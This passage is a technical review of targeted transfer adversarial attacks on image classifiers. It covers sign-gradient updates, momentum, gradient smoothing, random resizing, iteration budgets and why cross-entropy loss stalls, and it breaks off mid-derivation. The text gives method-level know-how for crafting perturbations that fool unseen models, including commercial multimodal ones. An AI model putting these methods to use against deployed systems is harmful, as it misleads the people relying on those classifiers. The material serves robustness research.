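# Iteration budgets and loss functions in targeted transfer attacks on image classifiers

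## How targeted transfer attacks work and how success is measured

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For an image classifier, the change, or perturbation, consists of small shifts in pixel values, often too small for a person to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, sort attacks first by the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose in advance, called the target class.

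They also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In the hardest case the attacker can neither inspect the classifier nor send it trial images. What remains is transfer: the attacker builds the perturbation on another classifier, the source model, whose weights are to hand, and hopes that the finished image also fools the unseen one, the black-box model. (Many papers, among them Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, use "target model" for the unseen classifier, a name that is easy to confuse with the target class.)

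Untargeted attacks transfer readily, but for years targeted attacks seemed to barely transfer unless the attacker trained extra models for each target class. After about 2020, researchers got much better results from simple attacks by running them longer and changing the loss function. Part of the earlier difficulty may therefore have come from short runs and poorly suited loss functions rather than from the task itself.

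### Counting successes

The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that the black-box model assigns to the target class. The untargeted success rate is the share it assigns to any class other than the true one. The targeted gap is the difference between these two rates on the same black-box model.

A high targeted success rate is harder to achieve than a high untargeted one. If a black-box model chose at random among 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack would succeed 99.9% of the time and a targeted attack 0.1%. Almost any method should therefore show some gap between the two rates, and the size of that gap matters more than its existence.

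Papers also differ in which images they count. Gu and colleagues define a "fooling rate" over only the images that fool the source model, so an attack's failures on its own source model don't lower its rate. The scoring in Kurakin and colleagues' competition counts every image. An image that the black-box model misclassifies before the attack would count as an untargeted success, so *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested only on images that all five of its networks classified correctly.

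### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Writing $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of one chosen class, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$. It is the standard loss for training classifiers and was for a long time the usual loss for attacking them.

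A classifier with three classes, dog, cat and sofa, might give a photograph of a dog logits of 5, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 94.6% for dog, 4.7% for cat and 0.6% for sofa. If the target class is sofa, the cross-entropy loss is about 5.05. If the attacker raises the sofa logit to 7 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of sofa rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. The logit margin, which is the target class's logit minus the highest other logit, rises from −5 to +2.

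An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class, while a targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target class, $J(x, y_t)$. As the target class's probability approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, which becomes a problem in long runs.

### The sign-gradient update

Most of the attacks in this literature descend from the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). In its targeted form, as Kurakin and colleagues give it, the attack starts from the clean image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

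$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i, y_t)) \,\}$$

Here $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the pixel values, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The usual bound is 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Clipping resets any value outside the bound to the nearest allowed value.

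Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, which a bound of 16 allows the attack to change to anything from 104 to 136. The step size is 2, and the gradient at this value is 0.0004. Because the gradient is positive, a higher red value would raise the loss, so the attack lowers the value to reduce the loss. The sign function keeps only the gradient's sign, +1, so the new value is 120 − 2 = 118. A gradient of 40 would have produced the same change. In an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, the attack changes all 268,203 values at once, each up or down by 2 depending on the sign of its gradient.

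If the sign stays the same, the pixel reaches 104 after eight steps, and clipping holds it there. If the sign flips, the pixel starts moving back. The bound limits only where the image can end up. A separate limit, the iteration budget, sets how many steps the attack may take.

Some early attacks tied the step size to the number of iterations. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) set the step size to the perturbation bound divided by the number of iterations, so ten iterations with a bound of 16 gave steps of 1.6. The perturbation can't exceed the bound, so it doesn't need to be clipped, but a pixel reaches the bound only if all ten steps change it in the same direction, and longer runs use smaller steps.

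### Momentum, smoothing and random resizing

Researchers noticed early that the plain update fits the perturbation closely to the source model, and that the closer the fit, the worse the perturbation tends to work on other models. Three additions to the update are meant to prevent this, and later papers usually combine them.

Momentum (MI) comes from the same 2017 paper. The attack keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of the sum:

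$$g_{i+1} = \mu \cdot g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i, y_t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_i, y_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})$$

Dividing by the gradient's $L_1$ norm (the sum of its absolute values) stops an iteration with large gradients from dominating the rest. The decay factor $\mu$ is normally 1, so all earlier normalised gradients count equally. Momentum is meant to prevent the attack from zigzagging into a poor local optimum that fools the source model but no other. In the untargeted tests of Dong and colleagues, with Inception-v3 as the source model and Inception-v4 as the black-box model, momentum raised the success rate after ten iterations from 22.8% to 48.8%. The attack fooled the source model every time, with or without momentum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (December 2025) still uses the momentum method and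 several of its descendants as the baselines to improve on.

Gradient smoothing (TI, for "translation-invariant") addresses a different kind of overfitting. Classifiers base their predictions on different regions of an image, and this is especially true of models with defences against attack. A perturbation that depends on the exact regions that matter to the source model may miss those that matter to the black-box model. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, therefore looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. Done directly this is expensive, since shifts of up to $k$ pixels each way require $(2k+1)^2$ gradients per step, or 441 for $k = 10$. They avoided the cost with an approximation. A convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to an image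 and to a slightly shifted copy, so its gradient at the shifted copy is close to its gradient at the original. It is then enough to compute one gradient, shift it in every direction and take a weighted average, which amounts to convolving it with a small matrix of weights $W$, the kernel:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x_i, y_t))$$

In effect, each pixel's gradient is replaced by an average over its neighbourhood, and two of the three kernels tested give smaller weights to larger shifts.

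Random resizing and padding (DI, for "diverse inputs") borrows from data augmentation, the practice of training a network on randomly altered copies of its images so that it does not memorise them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied the idea to the attack. At each step, with probability $p$, the source model receives a transformed copy of the current image in place of the image itself:

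$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_i; p), y_t)) \,\}$$

In their experiments, $p$ was 0.5. The transformation $T$ resized the image to a random side length from 299 to just under 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position on a 330-pixel canvas and filled the rest with zeros. Several of the same researchers had used random resizing and padding as a defence in the 2017 competition, where they placed second among 107 submissions. An attack that includes this operation has to find a perturbation that still works after the image is resized and padded.

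In Xie and colleagues' untargeted tests, combining DI and MI improved transfer more than either did alone. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the plain iterative attack succeeded on 14.8% of images, DI alone on 35.5%, MI alone on 36.6%, and the two together on 63.9%.

An attack that combines all three techniques transforms the image, computes the gradient, smooths it with the kernel, adds it to the running sum and then takes the sign. None of this needs additional training data or a new model. Cross-entropy can also be replaced with another loss function $J$ without changing the rest of the procedure.

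### The test set and the networks

The standard benchmark for targeted transfer is the 1,000-image development set from the NIPS 2017 competition, which Google Brain organised and Kurakin and colleagues describe. The organisers collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, so that no entrant could have trained on them. They labelled the images with a classifier trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories) and checked the labels by hand. In the targeted track, each image came with a target class. Later researchers have kept these assignments, which helps when comparing results because some target classes are harder to reach than others. If an attacker may choose the class that the model already ranks second, a targeted attack is little harder than an untargeted one.

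The competition drew its perturbation bound at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of images. Later work on targeted transfer mostly used 16.

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used this set with a bound of 16, a step size of 2 and four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 add skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it, and Inception-v3 applies filters of several sizes side by side. Each network served in turn as the source model, with the others as black-box models. The researchers deliberately varied the architectures because a black-box model that closely resembles the source models can make every attack look good.

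### The belief before 2020

Liu and colleagues were the first to study targeted transfer on ImageNet-scale networks. They took 100 images, chose for each a target class far in meaning from the true one, and optimised the perturbation on a single source model. The source model classified every perturbed image as its target class, but the other four networks did so for between 0% and 4% of the images. Untargeted attacks of about the same strength fooled the other networks on between 61% and 95% of the images. From ResNet-152 to VGG-16, for instance, untargeted success was 81% and targeted success was 1%.

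The average distortion in these attacks, as a root mean square, was about 23 out of 255, which is more than a bound of 16 would allow. Liu and colleagues used 100 iterations of Adam, a standard optimiser, and reported that the loss had converged by then, so too few steps alone is not an obvious explanation of this particular failure. However, they used cross-entropy and none of the three additions.

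They offered a partly geometric explanation. Around an example image, the boundaries of the region that each network labels correctly lined up well across networks, so a perturbation that leaves the region in one network tends to leave it in another. But in the two-dimensional slice they plotted, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so most target classes did not appear near the image in that slice.

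Liu and colleagues had more success when they optimised against four networks together. The fifth then classified 11% to 46% of the images as the target class, though the distortion was even larger. In the appendix to their momentum paper, Dong and colleagues cited Liu and colleagues and called targeted transfer from one ImageNet model "impossible". With six source models, 20 iterations and a bound of 48, three times the usual one, their targeted attacks succeeded 11% to 18% of the time on ordinary black-box models and less than 1% of the time on models trained on adversarial examples.

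Two teams in the competition also found little or no targeted transfer. FatFingers attacked 1,000 images with ten iterations on single source models. Its hit rates on other models were close to zero, although the attacks did lower those models' accuracy. The winning team, TsAIL, several of whose members co-wrote the momentum paper, saw no targeted transfer, so it aimed its entry at commonly used public networks. That entry scored 0.40, compared with 0.78 for the team's untargeted entry. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both tracks, left random image transformations out of his targeted attack because they badly hurt it even on the source models.

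Attackers had reasonable grounds for keeping runs short. The competition rules allowed 500 seconds for 100 images, and the leading targeted entries used most of it. Huang observed that untargeted attacks on undefended networks usually succeeded within three or four steps. Dong and colleagues had found that, without momentum, untargeted attacks transferred less well as iterations increased from one to ten, which suggested that more steps meant more overfitting. FatFingers reported that the number of iterations was the most important setting when attacking the models in its own ensemble, but it had access to those models. Most targeted attacks on unseen models used 20 iterations or fewer, a practice that Zhao and colleagues later questioned.

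## What changes when an attack runs for hundreds of iterations

An iterative attack usually fools its own source model within a few steps, but its success rate on a black-box model can take much longer to level off. "Convergence" can therefore mean two things. An attack has converged on the source model when that model gives the label the attacker wants and the loss has stopped improving. Transfer success has converged when further steps no longer raise the success rate on the black-box model. The attacker can observe only convergence on the source model.

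In *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks that includes its own experiments, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) tracked how often targeted attacks succeeded on the source models and on the target model, DenseNet-201. Success on the source models reached 100% almost immediately, while success on DenseNet-201 was still low. The success rate of one attack, which combined momentum with random resizing, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% on DenseNet-201 when the attack ran long enough. An attacker who stopped as soon as the source models were fooled would have missed most of that gain.

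More steps can help even after the source model is fooled. The image may have only just crossed that model's boundary into the target class, and the black-box model's boundary lies somewhere else. Further steps push the image deeper into the target class on the source model, which makes other models more likely to classify it as the target too.

### The 300-iteration experiments

Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks for 300 iterations and measured success on the black-box models during the run, to see whether earlier targeted attacks had stopped before transfer success converged.

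The first experiments used cross-entropy and compared five versions of the attack, each in untargeted and targeted form: the plain update, the update with MI, TI or DI alone, and the update with all three. The next experiments used all three additions together on every pairing of the four networks and compared loss functions. Further tests attacked several source models at once, chose target classes that the model ranked anywhere from second place to last place for the clean image, and sent the finished images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service.

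The untargeted curves levelled off early, while the targeted curves kept climbing for much longer. With cross-entropy and all three additions, the targeted success rates were:

| Source model | Black-box model | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
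| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 7.7% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the longer run added 15.7 percentage points to the success rate, 12.5 of them before iteration 100. Progress slows after that partly because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the attack succeeds on the source model.

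The choice of source model mattered more than the number of iterations. With VGG-16 as the source, targeted success never exceeded 0.7% on any other network, however long the attack ran. With Inception-v3, targeted success rose from under 1% at 20 iterations to between 2.0% and 2.9% at 300.

Longer runs helped most when the attack used several source models. In one test, Zhao and colleagues took six related networks, held out one as the black-box model and attacked the other five together. Averaged over the six choices of held-out network, the targeted success rate with cross-entropy loss rose from 51.6% at 20 iterations to 87.7% at 100. This was an easy setting, because each held-out network closely resembled some of the source models.

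*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan et al., 2022) repeated the single-model attack on the same 1,000 images, with the same bound and step size. With cross-entropy and 400 iterations, the success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 45.5%, close to the earlier 42.6%. The paper also reports success rates at 10, 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations. The targeted runs in this series used the logit loss, which raises the target class's logit directly, and the untargeted runs used cross-entropy.

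Their results for transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 show the contrast. With all three additions, untargeted success was 82.1% after ten iterations and 85.7% after 400. Targeted success was 1.5% after ten iterations, 7.9% after 100 and 10.9% after 400. After ten iterations, therefore, the untargeted attack had reached 96% of its final success rate and the targeted attack only 14%. The untargeted curve flattened well below 100%, so closeness to that limit can't be the only reason it flattened. However, the two attacks used different losses, so the contrast doesn't come from the attacker's goal alone.

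### Why long runs depend on random resizing

More iterations are not enough on their own. Zhao and colleagues found that even over 300 iterations, targeted success with only MI or only TI stayed about as poor as with the plain update, while DI alone raised it substantially. They point out that earlier attempts at targeted transfer had used only MI, so those attempts lacked DI as well as enough iterations.

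The figures of Qin and colleagues for targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with the logit loss, show how large the difference is:

| Additions to the update | 10 iterations | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| MI | 3.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| TI | 2.5% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| DI | 8.4% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 62.6% |
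| MI, TI and DI | 16.3% | 66.9% | 71.4% | 73.4% | 74.9% |

DI with ten iterations reaches 8.4%, and 400 iterations without any additions reach 4.5%. Together, DI and 400 iterations reach 62.6%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in DI, which draws a new image size and position at each step, whereas TI smooths the gradient with the same kernel every time. If a pattern of pixels raises the target class's score only because of how the source model processes an image at one exact size and position, it stops working when these change at the next step. Over hundreds of steps, the attack builds up mainly the patterns that work under many different draws, and these are more likely to work on another model. Momentum only steadies the direction of the update, so it can't correct for gradients that all fit the source model too closely.

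This explanation is plausible, but comparing DI with TI doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the two also change the image in different ways. A cleaner test would draw one size and position at the start and keep them for the whole run. Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

Qin and colleagues found that transformations other than random resizing also worked. Admix, which mixes other images into the input, reached 55.6% on the same pair of networks after 100 iterations and then stayed level. Drawing more transformations per step helped only a little. When Qin and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random resizings at each step, with all three additions and 400 iterations, success rose from 74.9% to 76.9% on DenseNet-121, from 62.8% to 66.9% on VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 11.2% on Inception-v3. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation, since 400 steps with one draw each already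 expose the perturbation to a wide variety of sizes and positions.

Another result suggests that longer runs can help even without randomness. At each step, Qin and colleagues' method, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), searches for the small change to the current image that most weakens the attack, then computes the gradient at the changed image. The aim is a perturbation that still works after small disturbances, because such a perturbation should also transfer to another model. With RAP added to the plain update, targeted success on DenseNet-121 rose from 4.8% at 100 iterations to 9.5% at 400, while the plain update alone stayed at around 5%. The benefit of DI may therefore come partly from computing gradients on disturbed copies of the image, whether or not the disturbance is random. RAP alone was still far less effective than DI alone.

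### Step size

A pixel can reach the perturbation bound within eight steps of size 2, so most of the iterations in a 300-iteration run rearrange a perturbation that could already have reached full size.

An attack that runs for hundreds of iterations needs a step size that does not shrink as the number of iterations grows. The older rule divides the perturbation bound by the number of iterations, so a 300-iteration attack would take steps of about 0.05 and could do little to correct early mistakes.

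The older rule also makes some early evidence against long runs hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues found that the plain untargeted attack transferred less successfully as iterations increased from one to ten, but the step size also shrank from 16 to 1.6. Qin and colleagues fixed the step size at 2 and found that transfer success rose with more iterations. Their plain untargeted attack from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 succeeded on 34.0% of images after ten iterations, 48.4% after 100 and 51.5% after 400.

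Once the step size is large enough, its exact value seems to matter little for targeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues tried step sizes from 1 to 5 with three loss functions and found only a slight advantage for larger steps. The choice may matter more against models with defences. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), larger steps needed fewer iterations and worked better on undefended models, but smaller steps worked better on defended ones.

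### What the extra iterations cost

Longer runs take little time per image. Zhao and colleagues needed about three seconds per image for 300 iterations on one NVIDIA Tesla P100 graphics card, processing 20 images at a time. At that rate, the whole 1,000-image test set takes about 50 minutes.

The 2017 competition allowed an average of five seconds per image, so a 300-iteration attack on one source model might have fitted within its limit on similar hardware. But the leading entries attacked several networks at once, and each extra network adds computation to every iteration. There is less reason for a tight limit outside a competition. Zhao and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to assume a real attacker can't run several thousand iterations.

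The number of iterations is a poor measure of computation when methods do different amounts of work per step. A better unit is the gradient evaluation, one forward and one backward pass through the source model for one copy of the image. The attack with MI, TI and DI needs one gradient evaluation per iteration. Some newer attacks average gradients over many points near the current image. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) settled on 20 points per step, as did *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) after comparing several such methods. Ten iterations with 20 points each take at least as many gradient evaluations as 200 iterations of the simpler attack. If both attacks run for ten iterations, the newer one therefore uses at least 20 times as much computation.

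RAP shows how much this can change a comparison. With Qin and colleagues' settings, each iteration needs eight gradient evaluations for the search and one for the update. The following figures are for targeted attacks from ResNet-50 with MI, TI, DI and the logit loss:

| Method | Iterations | Gradient evaluations | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 | 400 | 74.9% | 10.9% |
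| RAP | 100 | 900 | 56.7% | 12.7% |
| RAP | 400 | 3,600 | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| Ten resizings per step | 400 | 4,000 | 76.9% | 11.2% |

On DenseNet-121, RAP with 900 gradient evaluations does much worse than the unmodified attack with 400. With 3,600, RAP does better than the unmodified attack, but only slightly better than the attack that uses a similar amount of computation for extra resizings. On Inception-v3, RAP does more than twice as well as the attack with extra resizings while using about the same amount of computation, so computation alone doesn't explain RAP's advantage there.

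Suya and colleagues prefer to compare attacks by running time. They ran 11 attacks for 100 iterations each and then again for 30 minutes per batch of images. At equal iterations, the combination of momentum and random resizing did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which does more computation to stabilise its gradients. But the combination ran almost twice as fast, and it did better at equal running time. Running time includes all of an attack's computation, but it depends on the hardware and the code. The number of gradient evaluations is easier to compare across papers, though it leaves out computation outside the source model.

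### When longer runs stop helping

Few early studies could have shown where targeted success levels off. Suya and colleagues found that published tests of the iteration count went no higher than 30, and that studies with up to 1,000 iterations did not report results at intermediate counts. Some early results suggested that longer runs help. In face recognition, for example, *Face-Off* (2020) reported better transfer with 800 iterations than with 100.

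Qin and colleagues' results suggest that targeted success has roughly converged by 300 iterations when the attack uses MI, TI, DI and the logit loss. Between 200 and 300 iterations, success rose in all 12 pairings of source and black-box model. Between 300 and 400, it fell in nine pairings and rose in three, never by more than 1.5 percentage points. Success can peak earlier without the full set of additions. With DI alone, for example, success from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 peaked at 33.1% after 200 iterations and fell to 30.2% after 400.

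The 300-iteration budget has since become common. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that tests many attacks under shared settings, uses 300 iterations for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a similar range outside image classification, for targeted attacks on six commercial multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Average success was 69.5% at 100 iterations, 85.5% at 300, 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. Success fell on all six models between 300 and 400 iterations. However, the test used only 100 image pairs per model, so the average drop is three images per model, and most of it had disappeared by 500 iterations. These results look more like a plateau than a steady decline.

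Untargeted attacks gain less from long runs. Success levelled off at around ten iterations in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025), and rose more slowly after 20 to 30 iterations for many of the attacks in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024). Longer runs can also reduce success slightly. The success rate of Qin and colleagues' untargeted momentum attack from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 fell from 53.2% at ten iterations to 50.3% at 400.

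A common explanation is that later steps overfit the source model. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024), gradients computed close to the clean image transfer best, and later ones add progressively less. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), a plain iterative attack quickly improved its loss on the source model but soon stopped making progress on Inception-v3. Both findings agree with Qin and colleagues' tests, where the plain update gained little after iteration 100. They don't carry over to targeted attacks with DI, which gained most of their success after the tenth iteration.

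Attack success declines most clearly on models with defences. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, the success of an attack from Inception-v3 with all three additions rose and then fell on defended models as iterations increased. Suya and colleagues saw the same pattern in untargeted attacks on an Inception-v3 model trained on adversarial examples, where success peaked at around ten iterations. Zhao and colleagues tested no networks trained to resist attack, so their case for long runs applies to ordinary classifiers.

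### Checking for convergence

The advice to run attacks until they converge is older than the work on targeted transfer. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which lists running an attack for a limited number of iterations without checking for convergence as a common mistake in testing defences. A defence can look strong because the attack stopped too soon, and Zhao and colleagues note that other researchers later broke several published defences just by running attacks for longer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the number of steps needed differs substantially between attacks and between defences, so no single number is safe for every test.

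Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to comparisons between attacks. If one attack improves faster than another but levels off lower, a test at 20 iterations can rank them in the wrong order. They found this reversal between two loss functions.

Checking whether an attack has run long enough is harder for transfer attacks. Someone testing a defence can usually watch the loss on the model under attack. A transfer attacker sees only the source model, whose loss can be a poor guide to success on the target. In Suya and colleagues' targeted test, the source loss was still falling after success on DenseNet-201 had stopped rising. The source loss also kept improving for the attacker long after success on the adversarially trained Inception-v3 had peaked. They advise against using either success or loss on the source model to decide when to stop, and leave finding a better signal to future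 work.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem because they can test the black-box model and plot the attack's success rate at every iteration. But reporting only the highest point on that curve overstates what an attacker who can't see the curve could achieve. Fixing the budget in advance gives a fairer figure. For targeted attacks with all three additions on ordinary classifiers, an imperfect choice of budget makes little difference, since Qin and colleagues' success rates barely changed between 300 and 400 iterations.

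Individual images may also be fairly stable once they transfer. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) followed images through more than 500 iterations and found that once an image fooled another model, it usually kept doing so. This evidence is weakened by the exclusion of every image that did not transfer after 500 iterations, including any that had transferred earlier and then stopped.

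## Why cross-entropy stops improving the attack

With cross-entropy and all three additions, targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose by only about three percentage points between iterations 100 and 300. The usual explanation is that the gradient of the loss shrinks toward zero as the source model becomes nearly certain of the target class. The gradient does shrink, but this does not fully explain the plateau, because these attacks use the sign of the gradient and ignore its size.

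### The gradient on the target logit

Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy of the target class $t$ gives

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising the target logit $z_t$ changes both terms. The first falls by one for each unit of $z_t$, and the second rises at a rate of $e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the target probability $p_t$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t$$

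When the target probability $p_t$ is near 0, the gradient with respect to the target logit is close to −1, so a small increase in that logit lowers the loss by almost the same amount. The gradient is −0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. For any other class $i$, only the second term matters and the gradient is $p_i$, so the attack pushes that class's logit down with a strength equal to its probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the upward push on the target logit, $1 - p_t$, always equals the total downward push on the other logits.

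The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks quickly as the logit margin grows. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) considers the two-class case, where the target probability depends only on the margin between the two logits. This probability is close to 1 once the margin exceeds 6, and at a margin of 20 the competitor's probability is about two in a billion. In real runs on ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy, averaged over 100 images, quickly approached zero, which left little loss to reduce.

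### The gradient on the features

The attack changes the target logit by changing the image, which also changes the other 999 logits. The classifier's last layer receives a list of numbers that summarise the image, called the features $\phi$. It has a weight vector $W_i$ and a constant $b_i$ for each class $i$, and computes the class's logit as $z_i = W_i^T \phi + b_i$. Moving the features in the direction $W_i$ raises the logit of class $i$, and moving them in the direction $W_t - W_i$ raises the margin of the target class $t$ over class $i$.

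Multiplying each logit's gradient by its weight vector and adding the results gives the gradient on the features:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = -(1 - p_t)\, W_t + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i W_i = -\sum_{i \neq t} p_i \,(W_t - W_i)$$

Weng and colleagues derive the second form using the fact that $1 - p_t$ is the sum of the competitors' probabilities. It shows that cross-entropy increases the target's margin over every competitor at once, but weights each margin by that competitor's probability.

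A further rearrangement, which their paper does not make, separates the size of the gradient from its direction. Let $q_i = p_i / (1 - p_t)$ be a competitor's share of the probability that the target has not taken. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = -(1 - p_t)\Big(W_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i W_i\Big)$$

The factor $1 - p_t$ shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds, but the bracketed term, which sets the direction, need not shrink. The shares $q_i$ are a softmax over the competitors, so the target logit does not affect them.

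### An example with three logits

Suppose the source model has three classes, and the attack has raised the target logit to 10 while the other two logits are 4 and 2. The target probability is about 0.997, so the cross-entropy gradient on the target logit is about −0.003. The gradients on the other two logits add up to about 0.003, with 88% on the logit of 4 and 12% on the logit of 2.

Now let the target logit vary while the competitors stay at 4 and 2:

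| Target logit | Target probability | Gradient on the target logit | Share of the competitor at 4 | Share of the competitor at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | −0.984 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.468 | −0.532 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.867 | −0.133 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.997 | −0.003 | 88% | 12% |
| 14 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 | 88% | 12% |

The gradient in the last row is about 19,000 times smaller than in the first, but the shares are the same. They change only when the gap between the competitors' logits changes. If both competitors had a logit of 3, each would have a share of 50%. If the gap grew from 2 to 5, the stronger competitor's share would be more than 99%.

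The same rule applies with 1,000 classes. A class whose logit is 10 below the strongest competitor's has about 1/22,000 of that competitor's weight, so cross-entropy does almost nothing to increase the target's margin over that class in particular.

### The measured logit margin

Weng and colleagues followed the logits through 300 iterations on 50 random images, with ResNet-50 as the source model. They averaged the logits of the target class and its two strongest competitors. They also tracked a logit margin, which in this experiment is the target's average lead over its 20 strongest competitors.

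Under cross-entropy, all three logits and the margin rose rapidly in the first few iterations. The margin then stayed flat, at a reported value of around 10, while the three logits fell together.

Cross-entropy allows this joint fall because it depends only on the differences between logits. Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. For example, logits of 10, 4 and 2 give the same loss as logits of 8, 2 and 0. This explains why the loss doesn't prevent the fall, but not what causes it. The fall suggests that the attack was still changing the image after the margin had flattened, because a gradient of exactly zero could not have driven a long, steady decline.

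A margin of 10 also leaves some gradient. If 20 competitors were each 10 below the target, their combined probability would be about 0.0009, so the gradient on the target logit would be about a thousandth of its initial size.

Transfer kept improving after the margin seems to have levelled off in the first few iterations. In the same paper, which closely reproduces Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy results, targeted success from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 rose from 17.4% at 20 iterations to 29.1% at 300, so about 40% of the final success came after iteration 20. Random resizing may explain this, since it can keep making the perturbation less specific to the source model while the average margin stays the same. The source model's margin, like its loss, is therefore an incomplete guide to transfer.

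Cross-entropy stalls more sharply between other pairs of networks. Weng and colleagues also attacked VGG-16 with images crafted on VGG-19, a network of nearly the same design. With cross-entropy, the success rate was 40.7% after 20 iterations and only 43.1% after 300. With the logit loss, it rose from 65.6% to 84.2% over the same iterations, so a limit on what could transfer between these networks cannot explain the stall.

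### Why size alone cannot explain the stall

Both Zhao and colleagues and Weng and colleagues attribute the stall to a vanishing gradient. A small gradient isn't enough to explain it, because the sign-gradient update takes a full step no matter how small the gradient is. It would be enough in ordinary gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the gradient.

Momentum, at least as published, does not make the gradient's size matter again, because the MI formula divides each gradient by its norm. If the whole gradient shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so does its norm, and the result is unchanged. Smoothing and random resizing do not make size matter either, because the smoothing kernel's output is proportional to its input and the resizing does not depend on the gradient.

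Weng and colleagues themselves explain that two losses whose gradients differ by a constant factor perform alike because the iterative attack uses only the gradient's sign. The same reasoning applies to the factor $1 - p_t$, even though it changes from step to step.

The argument can be made exact. Define a soft version of the logit margin, in which the logarithm of a sum takes the place of the strongest competitor's logit:

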